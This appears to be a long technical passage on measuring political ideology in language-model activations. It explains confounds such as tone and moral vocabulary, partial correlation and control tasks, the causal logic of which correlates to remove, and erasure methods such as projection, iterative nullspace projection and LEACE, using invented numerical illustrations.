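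An average across collections of text can also hide differences between them. *EviDial* (2026) built a matrix for depression symptoms, using nine symptoms as traits and five assessment protocols as methods. Across all the data, the average correlation was 0.74 for the same symptom and 0.31 for different symptoms. These figures were 0.84 and 0.51 in the Chinese-language data, and 0.55 and 0.05 in the English-language data. The relationship between ideology and tone varies a lot between periods and platforms, so an ideology direction needs a separate matrix for each collection.

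### Partial correlation and incremental prediction

Partial correlation estimates how strongly two measures would correlate if a third were held constant. For measures x and y, adjusting for z, it is

r(x,y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Adjusting for ideology ratings clearly separates the two directions in the invented tables. The passing direction's correlation with sentiment ratings shrinks from −0.14 to −0.04, while the failing direction's goes from −0.69 to −0.72.

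Adjusting for sentiment instead makes the failing direction look misleadingly good. Its correlation with ideology ratings rises from 0.53 to 0.59 because the adjustment removes tone that added noise to its scores. The test shows that the scores contain information about ideology beyond tone, but not whether they also contain tone.

Incremental prediction has the same limitation. The researcher predicts ideology ratings from the tone ratings, then adds the ideology score as a predictor and checks how much the predictions improve on new texts. In the invented example, sentiment ratings alone explain about 3% of the variance in ideology ratings. Adding the failing direction's scores raises this to about 36%, so the direction appears to succeed.

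Both methods also assume the researcher has measured the adjusting variable accurately. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with 120 days of simulated data in which hot weather increases both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced this only to 0.33, because the ratings were noisy. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02.

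Noisy tone ratings could also make a direction that contains only tone seem to predict ideology after adjustment. Noisy ideology ratings make a clean direction look slightly contaminated. In the invented tables, the direction that passes contains no tone, and its remaining correlation of −0.04 comes entirely from imperfect ideology ratings.

Collecting more texts makes false positives more likely, because a larger sample can detect the small correlation that the adjustment failed to remove. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, the underlying correlations were only 0.2 and the measures had a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable. With 30,000 observations, the test wrongly found an independent effect 25% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. Tam's collection has more than six times that many tweets. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models,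 which include measurement error explicitly.

Even with perfect measurements, partial correlation can't show why tone and ideology go together. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that researchers use the same statistical test whether the third variable causes the other two or transmits an effect from one to the other. Being in opposition might make a party's members angry whatever they believe, or their beliefs might make them angry about a particular law. The test would not distinguish between these two kinds of anger.

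### Control tasks

A probe can also be accurate because it has memorized its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks to check for this. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word the same random tag everywhere it appeared. The tags had no linguistic pattern, so a probe could only memorize them.

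Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network did about as well on the real task (97.3%) but scored 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its accuracy was therefore much weaker evidence of what ELMo represented. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), which criticizes the method, notes that the best model for a control task is one that memorizes.

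For political text, the equivalent would be to assign each politician a random party and label everything they wrote with it. If a probe could predict these labels for new tweets by the same politicians, it would be identifying authors. This check would have been useful for the tweets Tam used.

But a control task can't detect a real correlate such as tone. In the 70/40 illustration, a probe that reads only tone gets the politics right 65% of the time. On random labels, which have no relation to tone, it would get about 50%. Its selectivity would be 15 points, all from tone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. That conclusion is too strong for any property that has correlates.

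It works better to shuffle labels only among examples that match on the correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would let it recover an answer. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting a state's position. To control for position, the study shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which kept the labels' relationship with position but removed any other pattern. Probes trained on the real labels still had a higher AUC than probes trained on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

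To create control labels for an ideology probe, a researcher could shuffle the left and right labels among texts with the same tone rating. In the 70/40 illustration, a probe that uses only tone would then be 65% accurate on both the real and the control labels, so its selectivity would be zero. A probe that uses only stance would be 100% accurate on the real labels, which is 35 points above the same 65% control. As with incremental prediction, a positive result would show that the probe uses something besides tone, but wouldn't rule out that it also uses tone.

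### The non-identification argument

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, argue that researchers too often take a convenient geometric quantity, such as the cosine similarity between two texts' embeddings, and call it a measure of a social concept without enough validation. Part of their case is a proof that learning from unlabelled text can't by itself isolate the concept. It has three steps:

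1. Assume that each text depends on a target property c, such as ideology, and nuisance properties z, such as tone. All of them are independent and normally distributed with equal variance.
2. Rotate the axes. With one nuisance property and a 45-degree rotation, the new axes are (c + z)/√2 and (c − z)/√2. These mixtures are also independent and normal, with the same variance as before.
3. A model that uses the mixed axes can reverse the rotation when it generates text, so it produces exactly the same distribution of texts as a model that uses the original ones. A training objective that depends only on how probable the texts are can't tell the two models apart.

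Li and colleagues conclude that the target is "inextricably mixed" with the nuisances. Their proof shows only that the training objective does not favour the unmixed axes. A model might still learn those axes for some other reason, and activations in real language models may not be normally distributed with equal variance.

The proposition also concerns unsupervised representations, so it doesn't apply unchanged to supervised probes. Left and right labels break the symmetry, because c predicts them better than either mixture does. Mean-difference directions and logistic-regression probes both use such labels, so any tone in them comes instead from the correlation between the labels and tone in the training texts. Kumar and colleagues' proof is more relevant to these probes because it covers supervised classifiers.

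### A validity protocol and an audit

Li and colleagues propose that researchers define the concept and list its likely nuisances, design the measure to reduce their influence (for example, by subtracting the score of a neutralized rewrite of the same text), and then report several kinds of evidence. They start with stability, meaning whether the scores survive small, reasonable changes to the method. Agreement with an independent measure comes next. The check they consider most diagnostic combines discriminant and incremental validity in three regressions:

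Ĉ = α + Σₖ γₖZₖ + ε

L = α + Σₖ δₖZₖ + u

L = α + βĈ + Σₖ δₖZₖ + u

Here Ĉ is the score, each Zₖ is a nuisance and L is an outside label for the concept, such as a human rating of ideology. The first regression shows how much of the score the nuisances explain. Comparing the other two shows whether the score improves prediction of the label. The protocol also suggests testing whether the score separates groups known to differ and whether it predicts relevant outcomes.

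Li and colleagues tried part of the protocol on a score for gratitude in Reddit comments. Length and punctuation explained only 2% of the variance in the score, but a set of "topic" variables explained 78%. The topic variables came from word frequencies, and people most often express gratitude by writing "thanks". Together with length and punctuation, the topic variables predicted the human gratitude labels with an AUC of 0.966, or 0.983 when the score was added. The supposed nuisances therefore seem to contain much of the concept itself, although Li and colleagues take the 78% as a sign that nuisances largely determine the score.

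An ideology researcher could make the same mistake by treating all political vocabulary as a nuisance variable. A high figure in the first regression is evidence of contamination only if the nuisance variables don't themselves measure ideology.

Li and colleagues also audited 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose measures of social concepts. None received a "yes" for discriminant validity, a rating that required an explicit test that the measure was distinct from nuisances such as length, style or topic. Eleven received "partial" and six "no". Ratings for convergent validity were only slightly better, with one "yes", twelve "partial" and four "no".

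Of the eight papers on political ideology, bias or values, five received "partial" for discriminant validity and three received "no". Two of the five separate ideology from a related property, but neither reports formal tests against nuisance variables. Sinno and colleagues measure ideology in news paragraphs along several dimensions and separate it from stance. Bang and colleagues separate what a model says about politics from how positive its wording is.

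The audit covers papers chosen for their influence rather than at random, and it doesn't report agreement between independent coders. It includes none of the four main studies of ideology directions. Its rubric gives a correlation with DW-NOMINATE as an example of full convergent evidence. That example wouldn't apply to the directions fitted by Kim and colleagues, because DW-NOMINATE supplied their training labels. Their comparison with Ad Fontes ratings of news outlets is closer to the rubric's standard.

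## Which correlates should be removed, and which belong to ideology?

Whether to remove anger from an ideology measure depends on why the two go together and on what the researcher means by ideology, not on how strongly they correlate. Removing the anger should improve the measure if it comes from being in opposition, but discards evidence about a person's ideology if it comes from that ideology.

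### What does "ideology" cover?

Defining ideology as a pattern of stances restricts it to positions on issues, but other accounts give values a central role. *A moral house divided* argues that conservative and progressive positions grow out of everyday moral reasoning, and reports that beliefs about ideal families and parenting directly affect political judgements. Ideology can also mean identifying with a group. According to *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, how this identification affects the values people endorse depends on which group those values apply to.

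These definitions classify some people differently. A voter who calls herself conservative and cares about patriotism and tradition may also want a higher minimum wage, which puts her on the right by identity and values but on the left by her position on wages. Such combinations are common in the United States. *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* (Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer, 2023) cites evidence that many ideologically conservative voters support progressive economic policies. It also cites research in which Republican voters were particularly likely to keep voting for politicians who had voted against their policy preferences. The paper attributes this to voters' symbolic preferences, such as moral values, which can outweigh policy.

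Li and colleagues propose a protocol that would make researchers decide which correlates belong to ideology before they measure anything. Researchers would collect documents that clearly express the concept, documents that clearly don't, and borderline ones, and experts would judge whether the measure ranks them plausibly. A patriotic argument for a higher minimum wage would be a useful borderline document, because experts would have to agree on a definition before they could rank it.

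### Why does the correlate go with ideology?

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) explains when adjusting for a variable improves an estimate of a causal effect and when it makes it worse. The same reasoning applies to an ideology direction if we treat the score as the outcome and ask how ideology affects it.

Sometimes a third factor produces the correlate. In the Canadian parliament, much of the difference in tone came from whether speakers were in government or opposition. Removing that tone would make scores depend less on who governs, without losing information about ideology. Accuracy might fall on speeches from the same parliament, but only because the direction would lose a cue that fails when the government changes. Platform can also produce a correlate. If a collection takes its left-wing texts from Twitter and its right-wing texts from floor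 debates, rudeness will correlate with left-wing ideology in that collection.

Adjusting for the third factor itself is better than adjusting for tone, because tone can have other causes. But this requires texts from each side in both roles, as in the two Canadian parliaments combined, or on both platforms.

Ideology can also cause the correlate. For example, left-wing writers are often hostile toward conservative politicians because they oppose what those politicians do. Cinelli and colleagues use the term "mediator" for a variable that transmits part of an effect, as this hostility does. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure, an error known as over-control. Adjusting for a proxy of the mediator also removes some of that effect. A toxicity score is such a proxy because it rises with hostility toward partisan targets, though it also rises with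 rudeness unrelated to politics.

An invented example shows how over-control can reorder people. Suppose a score measures ideology perfectly, with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1, and negative values on the left. It correlates at −0.6 with hostility toward a conservative politician, which is also scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To remove everything that hostility predicts, a researcher adds 0.6 times each writer's hostility to their score. Two writers both start at −1. The one with average hostility stays there, but the one whose hostility is two standard deviations above average moves to −1 + 1.2 = +0.2, which wrongly places a left-wing writer to the right of centre.

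Across all writers, the corrected score correlates with ideology at 0.8 instead of 1. It doesn't correlate with hostility, so a researcher who checked only that would think the correction had worked. The drop to 0.8 comes from choosing the wrong thing to remove, and is separate from any stance information lost as a side effect of the algebra used to remove it.

Selecting or matching texts on a consequence of ideology can even create a correlation that wasn't there before. In another invented collection, half of each side's texts come from the opposition, and both side and role affect how many texts are rude:

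| | In government | In opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing texts that are rude | 10% | 60% |
| Right-wing texts that are rude | 40% | 90% |

A researcher removes rudeness by comparing rude texts only with rude texts and polite texts only with polite ones. Among the rude texts, 86% of the left-wing ones come from the opposition, compared with 69% of the right-wing ones. Among the polite texts, the figures are 31% and 14%. Within each group, opposition words such as "resign" now indicate a left-wing text, although both sides were in opposition equally often overall. This happens because the left is less often rude in this collection, so when a left-wing text is rude, the rudeness is more likely to have another cause, such as being in opposition.

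Social mobility researchers have the same problem. *When less conditioning provides better estimates* warns against adjusting for the father's education when estimating how a mother's education affects her child's. The adjustment can create a spurious association between the mother's education and unmeasured attributes of the father.

Appeals to authority or purity are harder to place in a causal diagram, because they may be part of the position. Someone who wants longer prison sentences because people must respect the law is expressing both a policy and a reason for it. Removing the appeal to authority leaves a measure of the policy alone, which omits part of the person's ideology if ideology includes the reason.

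### Changing the moral language but not the position

Moral reframing means arguing for a position in terms of the other side's values, so experiments on it can separate moral language from position. For *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, Voelkel and Feinberg (2017) wrote two messages against Donald Trump. One accused him of disloyalty, citing his avoidance of the Vietnam draft, and the other accused him of unfairness, citing discrimination against Muslims. Conservatives who read the loyalty message rated their likelihood of voting for him at 56 out of 100, compared with 75 for those who read the fairness message. Only 85 conservatives took part, and the messages differed in the facts they cited as well as in their moral language.

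In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) wrote two arguments of similar length for each of nine stances. One appealed to the "individualizing" foundations of care and fairness, and the other to the "binding" foundations of loyalty, authority and purity. The individualizing argument for universal healthcare is that everyone should have access to doctors and medicine, not only the rich. The binding argument is that it would rid America of infectious diseases and keep the country strong against its enemies.

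The 375 American respondents rated their agreement with the stances on a scale from −100 to 100, then did so again about a week later, after reading one type of argument or none. Compared with those who read none, conservatives moved 8.0 points towards the stances after binding arguments and 9.2 after individualizing ones. Liberals moved 8.9 points after individualizing arguments, but binding arguments had no significant effect on them.

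Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer varied policy and moral language independently. They described a fictional Democratic presidential candidate with a moderately or highly progressive economic platform, and gave the platform a binding, individualizing or technical frame, or no frame. Compared with no frame, the binding frame made the candidate's values seem more conservative and the individualizing frame made them seem less so. The binding frame also increased support for him, while the choice of platform had small, inconsistent effects on support. Changing only the moral language can therefore make a politician's values seem more conservative.

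### Should moral vocabulary be removed?

The main argument for removing moral vocabulary is that a measure of position should recognize a position whatever moral language is used to defend it. For example, Jansson and Strimling's individualizing argument against cutting military funding is that the armed forces protect human rights, free speech and people who are not well off. A direction that associates rights and equality with the left could score this text as left-wing, although the text defends a typically conservative position.

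The moral language associated with a policy can also change. Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer point out that the American labour movement tied progressive economic policies to loyalty and solidarity, and the religious left combined redistribution with religion. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Power of Dressing Progressive Economic Policies in Conservative Clothes*, Voelkel says that the current alignment of policies and values is rather flexible, though people take it to be inevitable. A direction fitted to recent American text could therefore place an old trade union speech too far right.

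The reasons people give for a stance contain information about their ideology that the stance alone does not. In a pilot study with 88 participants, Jansson and Strimling asked liberals and conservatives to argue for the same ten stances. Liberals used a higher proportion of individualizing arguments, while conservatives used individualizing and binding arguments equally often. Deliberate reframing is unlikely to hide this difference in most ordinary text. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) cites research in which people rarely reframed their arguments spontaneously, even when they could win a cash prize for being persuasive.

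If ideology includes group identity, another reason to keep moral vocabulary is that it may signal which side a writer belongs to. *The Puzzle of Moral Foundations Theory*, a page of course notes, suggests that reframing may work partly because moral terms give readers cues about a message's source. If so, the vocabulary would be evidence of ideology even if the writer didn't hold the values it expresses.

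As with tone, regression can't settle the dispute. In Jansson and Strimling's main analysis, the effect of binding arguments grew by about 3.2 points with each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point ideology scale. But among people who had read those arguments, ideology no longer predicted opinion change after adjusting for the moral values each person endorsed. The adjustment correctly removed a common cause if values lead people to adopt an ideology, but it wrongly removed part of ideology's own effect if ideology leads people to adopt values. Jansson and Strimling say the causal order is still an open question.

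The evidence is stronger for counting values as part of ideology than for counting vocabulary. In one sample, liberals rated the binding foundations 1.8 on average on a scale from 0 to 5, and conservatives rated them 2.9. But the links between conservatism and moral words were weak in Frimer's data and inconsistent in direction in Wang and Inbar's. A researcher who wants to include values should therefore measure whether a writer treats obedience or equality as a reason for a policy, not how often the writer uses related words.

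Whether to remove moral vocabulary matters more for some issues than for others. *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (2026) describes traditional economic debates as centring on efficiency and outcomes. It also cites research in which support for restricting immigration correlated with loyalty, authority and sanctity, and opposition with care and fairness. Removing moral vocabulary would presumably take more from an immigration direction than from a tax direction. A researcher who can't decide can report scores with and without the removal and see whether the conclusion changes.

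### One text, three uses

Here is an invented text against a tax cut:

"This tax cut is a disgrace. It betrays the soldiers and families who kept faith with America, and the Republican senators who wrote it should be ashamed."

Opposing the tax cut is a left-wing position in American politics, but the appeal to loyalty is one that moral foundations theory associates with conservatives. Suppose a direction comes from a collection in which right-wing texts are more often negative, and that we can divide the text's score into four parts. The numbers are invented, and negative values are on the left:

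| Part of the text | Contribution to the score | Measuring policy position | Detecting slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition to the tax cut | −1.0 | Keep | Keep |
| Generally negative tone | +0.5 | Remove | Remove |
| Hostility toward Republican senators | −0.6 | Remove | Keep |
| Loyalty language | +0.4 | Remove | Keep |
| Total | −0.7 | −1.0 | −1.2 |

If a language model wrote this text when asked about the tax cut, a measure of the model's policy position should count only the text's opposition to the tax cut. The text then scores −1.0, the same as a calm paragraph opposing the tax cut because of the deficit. A researcher who defines ideology as positions plus values would also count the loyalty language, which changes the score to −0.6.

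In a news article, hostility toward one party's politicians is part of the slant. Chatterjee examined 1,424 articles to test whether sentiment toward Trump affected ideology labels directly or through sentiment toward politics more generally. The direct effect was much larger under all four sets of labels, although the total effect for expert labels narrowly missed statistical significance. This is a reason to keep sentiment toward partisan targets when removing general negativity. An article about a factory closure, for example, would contain general negativity whichever side published it. Loyalty language should also be kept if the measure is meant to match readers' impressions, because a binding frame changed how participants saw the fictional candidate's values.

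The right correction for steering depends on what the output should contain. Steering left with the uncorrected direction would make the model more opposed to the tax cut and more hostile to Republicans. It would also reduce loyalty language and make the general tone more positive. Someone who wanted the model to persuade conservatives to oppose the tax cut should remove the moral component, because losing loyalty language would weaken a patriotic appeal. They would probably remove the hostility too. Someone who wanted a realistic imitation of a progressive activist might keep both.

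Removing values from a steering direction may also weaken its effect on positions. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models answers to a moral questionnaire that either endorsed or rejected one value, and told each model that the answers described its own moral orientation. Each model then took the Political Compass Test, which scores economic and social positions from −10 to 10. Endorsing fairness instead of rejecting it moved the models an average of 6.5 points towards the economic left, and endorsing authority moved them 6.8 points towards the authoritarian end. The experiment used prompts, not steering directions, and some of the shift may come from models repeating the values they were given, because the test itself asks about personal values and religion.

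## How is a nuisance direction projected out of an ideology direction?

To remove tone from an ideology direction, a researcher can fit a second direction for tone and subtract the ideology direction's component along it. But the tone direction is often fitted on the same skewed texts as the ideology direction, so it partly captures ideology too, and subtracting it can leave the ideology direction correlated with tone in the opposite sense.

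### Removing one direction

Let d be the ideology direction and n the nuisance direction. The corrected direction is

d' = d − ((d·n)/(n·n))n

Projecting a nuisance direction n out of an ideology direction d gives d' = d − ((d·n)/(n·n)) n. The fraction is the multiple of n to subtract. The result has no component along n, because d'·n = d·n − d·n = 0. The length of n cancels, so it doesn't affect d'.

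In the running illustration, whose numbers are all invented, 70% of the right-wing texts and 40% of the left-wing ones are negative, and d = 2u − 0.6v, where u is the stance axis and v the tone axis. Suppose a researcher fits the tone direction to the same texts, as the average positive text minus the average negative one. A third of the positive texts are right-wing, so their average stance is −0.33. Seven in eleven of the negative texts are right-wing, so theirs is +0.27. The tone direction is therefore

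n = 2v − 0.61u

With v three times as long as u, and components written as (stance, tone), d is (2, −1.8) and n is (−0.61, 6). The projection goes as follows:

1. d·n = 2 × (−0.61) + (−1.8) × 6 = −12.0
2. n·n = 0.61² + 6² = 36.4
3. (d·n)/(n·n) = −0.33
4. d' = (2, −1.8) + 0.33 × (−0.61, 6) = (1.80, 0.18)

Projection raises the cosine with the stance axis from 0.74 to 0.995 here, but this improvement depends on the length of v relative to u. If v is only as long as u, projection moves d from (2, −0.6) to (1.67, 0.50), which reverses the sign of its tone component but leaves its cosine at 0.96. If v is a third as long as u, projection lowers the cosine from 0.995 to 0.74.

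The illustration has only two dimensions, so d' must lie along the one line perpendicular to n, whatever d was. It therefore tilts away from the stance axis by the same angle as n tilts away from the tone axis. The longer the tone axis, the smaller the political share of n.

The scores are the same in all three cases. A text's score along d' is proportional to s + 0.3t, where s is the text's side and t its tone. Every text is now on the correct side of zero, which isn't true with d when the tone axis is long, but the scores still contain some tone. When v is three times as long as u, d' is the direction u + 0.034v from the discussion of overlap. Its scores contain tone even though they are uncorrelated with tone.

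This happens because, for a two-way label, the mean difference points in the same direction as the covariance between the activations and the label. Making d' perpendicular to n therefore makes the scores along d' uncorrelated with tone across the collection. A pure stance score would correlate with tone at about −0.30 here, so forcing the correlation to zero overcorrects.

### Regression on stance and tone together

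The remedy is to estimate both directions at once. A joint regression treats the activation as the outcome and fits

h = a + s·b₁ + t·b₂ + e

by least squares, separately for each number in the activation. Here a is a constant vector and e is the error. The vector b₁ estimates how activations change with stance when tone stays the same, and b₂ does the reverse. In the illustration h is exactly s·u + t·v, so the regression returns b₁ = u and b₂ = v, however long v is.

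Comparing texts by hand gives the same result. Negative right-wing texts are at u − v and negative left-wing texts are at −u − v, so they differ by 2u. Positive right-wing and left-wing texts also differ by 2u. Joint regression averages such comparisons, so it requires some texts of each tone on each side. If every right-wing text were angry and every left-wing text cheerful, it couldn't separate ideology from tone. It also assumes that a change of tone moves left-wing and right-wing activations in the same way, unless the researcher adds a term for the difference.

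Its weakness is that it needs accurate tone labels. The table shows what happens if 20% of them are wrong at random, with scores scaled so that stance contributes +1 or −1.

| Method | Cosine with stance, long tone axis | Score | Cosine with stance, equal axes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.74 | s − 2.7t | 0.96 | s − 0.3t |
| Projection, tone direction from the same texts | 0.995 | s + 0.3t | 0.96 | s + 0.3t |
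| Joint regression, correct labels | 1 | s | 1 | s |
| Joint regression, 20% of labels wrong | 0.86 | s − 1.8t | 0.98 | s − 0.2t |
| The same regression, then projecting out b₂ | 1 | s | 1 | s |

When the tone axis is long and the tone labels are noisy, joint regression still ranks an angry left-wing text above a cheerful right-wing one. The labels capture only part of the difference in tone between the sides, so the regression attributes the rest to stance. Westfall and Yarkoni's ice cream example has the same problem. Plain projection is unaffected in this illustration because random label errors shorten n without changing its direction.

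The last row combines the two methods. Random errors also shorten b₂ without turning it away from v, so projecting b₂ out of b₁ recovers the stance axis in both cases. This seems the best default for reading, but it requires the errors to be random within each side. A toxicity classifier's errors over dialect or topic are not random in this way.

### When the stance and tone axes themselves overlap

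So far u and v have been perpendicular. But a model might represent conservative positions partly along the same dimensions as negativity or formality. In that case, no single direction works well for both reading ideology and steering it.

As another invented example, let u and v both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5. Projecting v out of u gives u − 0.5v, which has length 0.87. Scores along this direction contain no tone, so it is the right direction for reading. But if the activations also contain equal random noise in every dimension, the difference between left and right is 13% smaller relative to that noise than it would be along u. If the cosine between u and v were 0.9, it would be 56% smaller.

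Steering with u, which joint regression estimates, changes stance alone. Adding u − 0.5v instead moves the model one unit to the right and also half a unit towards negativity. But u is a contaminated measure of stance, because its score is s + 0.5t, which includes sentiment. A researcher who wants to both steer and measure therefore needs u for steering and u − 0.5v for measuring.

### Removing several directions

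To remove sentiment, toxicity and formality together, put their directions side by side as the columns of a matrix N. The corrected direction is

d' = d − N(NᵀN)⁻¹Nᵀd

where ᵀ marks the transpose. This removes everything in d that any combination of the nuisance directions could produce.

Applying the one-direction formula repeatedly gives the same answer as removing all the nuisance directions at once only if those directions are perpendicular. Sentiment and toxicity are unlikely to be. In an invented example with axes for stance, positive tone and rudeness, the ideology direction is d = (1, −0.5, 0.5) and the sentiment direction is (0, 1, 0). The toxicity direction is (0, −0.6, 0.8), because toxic texts tend to be negative in tone.

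- Removing sentiment first gives (1, 0, 0.5). Removing toxicity from that gives (1, 0.24, 0.18), which has a sentiment component again.
- Removing toxicity first and then sentiment gives (1, 0, −0.06), a different answer that still contains some toxicity.
- Removing both with the matrix formula gives (1, 0, 0).

Subtracting the toxicity direction after sentiment has been removed reintroduces sentiment, because the toxicity direction includes negativity. Repeating the formula works if the researcher first makes the toxicity direction perpendicular to the sentiment direction. If the two are nearly parallel, however, the remainder of the toxicity direction is mostly estimation error, and projecting it out removes an almost arbitrary dimension.

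Removing a single nuisance may also require projecting out more than one direction. Two of Braun's steering vectors for the same behaviour had a cosine of only 0.07, so projecting out one of them would leave 99.8% of the other's length. If tone directions vary as much, projecting out the one fitted to tweets may remove very little of the one that matters in speeches.

The length that d loses in the projection is worth reporting. Projecting out ten random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically removes about 0.2% of d's squared length. A much larger loss shows that d overlaps with the nuisance directions, but not whether this is because d contains tone or because the nuisance directions contain political content.

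### Editing the direction or erasing the attribute

Projecting a nuisance direction n, such as tone, out of the ideology direction d changes d and leaves the activations alone. The alternative is to erase n from the activations, so that nothing fitted to them later can use it. The choice often doesn't matter when scoring text with a fixed direction. If P is the orthogonal projection that removes n and h is an activation, then (Ph)·d = h·(Pd), so both methods give the same score.

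Projecting tone out of an ideology direction doesn't change the activations, so a new probe trained on them can pick up tone again. If tone is erased from the activations instead, a new probe can't use whatever the erasure removed. The choice also affects steering. When the edited direction is added, the model can still vary its tone. Erasing tone while the model runs removes that information from every later layer, including any that need it to recognize that a user is upset.

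### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced an erasure method called iterative nullspace projection. The nullspace of a linear classifier is the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero. The method has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the nuisance attribute from the activations.
2. Project every activation onto the classifier's nullspace, which makes that classifier useless.
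3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and project again.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Each new classifier is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the final vectors keep only the dimensions that none of them used. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on word vectors, where a linear classifier could at first separate male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds, linear accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

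In the 70/40 illustration, this procedure would destroy the ideology measure. The first classifier finds the tone axis, and projection removes it. Only stance remains, but stance still predicts tone. Labeling every right-wing text negative and every left-wing text positive is right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for labeling every text negative. Because tone is still predictable, the stopping rule is not met, and a second round removes stance. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the damage would be slower.

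Kumar and colleagues prove that this failure is more general. When a tone probe also puts weight on stance, the first projection either mixes the two sets of features or damages the stance features while leaving the tone features unchanged. Later rounds can't repair this, and enough of them can shrink the whole representation to zero.

The experiments included natural language inference and tweets. As the correlation between the main task and the unwanted attribute increased, nullspace projection removed more of the features the task needed, until the main classifier did no better than chance. The method also harmed classifiers that hadn't used the unwanted attribute, either by making them start to use it or by lowering their accuracy. A researcher therefore can't conclude that an ideology probe relied on tone just because it got worse after tone was removed.

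Many rounds of projection may be unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) projected out only the difference between the two class means. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues (2023) explain in *LEACE* why one projection can be enough. They prove that linear classifiers can learn nothing about an attribute exactly when every class has the same average activation. Equal averages prevent this learning because, for any convex loss (a standard type of penalty for wrong predictions), a linear classifier does at least as badly on the real activations as it would if each one were replaced by its class average. If the averages are equal, that replacement makes every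 text look the same, so the classifier can only give a constant answer, and it can do no better than that on the real activations.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W(x − E[X])

where x is an activation, E[X] is the average activation, W is a whitening matrix (it rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction), W⁺ undoes the whitening, and P projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the attribute. The steps are:

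1. Subtract the average activation.
2. Whiten the result.
3. Keep only the part that covaries with the attribute.
4. Undo the whitening, and subtract this part from the original activation.

For one two-way attribute such as tone, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − c · (cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[X])) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

where c is the covariance between the activations and the tone label, and Σ is the covariance of the activations. The term cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[X]) is the best linear guess of a text's tone. LEACE makes that guess, then subtracts the part of the activation that goes with it.

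Belrose and colleagues show that projecting at right angles usually doesn't do the least harm, contrary to what Ravfogel and colleagues had argued. The projection must eliminate c to make the averages equal, but more than one projection does this, and LEACE uses the one that moves the activations least on average. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 and still left part of speech more predictable than chance.

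LEACE guarantees that, on the data used to fit it, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant one, for any convex loss. The guarantee doesn't cover new texts, neural networks, or subsets of the data. LEACE also accepts graded ratings, such as toxicity from 0 to 1, but then the guarantee applies only to squared error.

Because the guarantee holds by construction, some tests of it are uninformative. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a well-fitted linear probe will always have an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE. This score is not evidence that tone has been removed from other texts.

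Erasing an attribute from the whole model takes more care, since a change at one layer alters the activations at the next. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE one layer at a time, fitting it at each layer to activations that already reflect the earlier erasures. When they removed part of speech from LLaMA 7B this way, the model's loss in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. It rose to 3.24 with an older method that also equalizes the averages, and stayed at 0.69 when they removed random directions. Using only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech. A study that erased tone to see whether a model's political answers change would likewise need to compare erasure methods and test random directions.

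### Erasing tone within each side

LEACE does not solve the problem of skewed texts. In the 70/40 illustration, it moves every text onto the stance axis, at these positions:

| Text | Position after LEACE |
|---|---|
| right-wing, positive tone | +1.33 |
| right-wing, negative tone | +0.73 |
| left-wing, positive tone | −0.67 |
| left-wing, negative tone | −1.27 |

The positive texts average zero because twice as many of them are left-wing as right-wing. The negative texts also average zero, so no linear classifier can predict tone across the collection. Among the right-wing texts alone, however, tone can be predicted perfectly from position. These positions are the same as the s + 0.3t scores from projection, up to a constant.

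He, Li and colleagues call this conditional leakage and prove that it is unavoidable for methods like LEACE. If stance and tone are correlated, no representation can hide tone from linear classifiers both across the whole collection and within each side unless it loses all linear information about stance. If tone is hidden within each side, the average position of texts depends only on their side. If the sides have different averages and one side is angrier, angry texts must then have a different average from cheerful ones across the whole collection.

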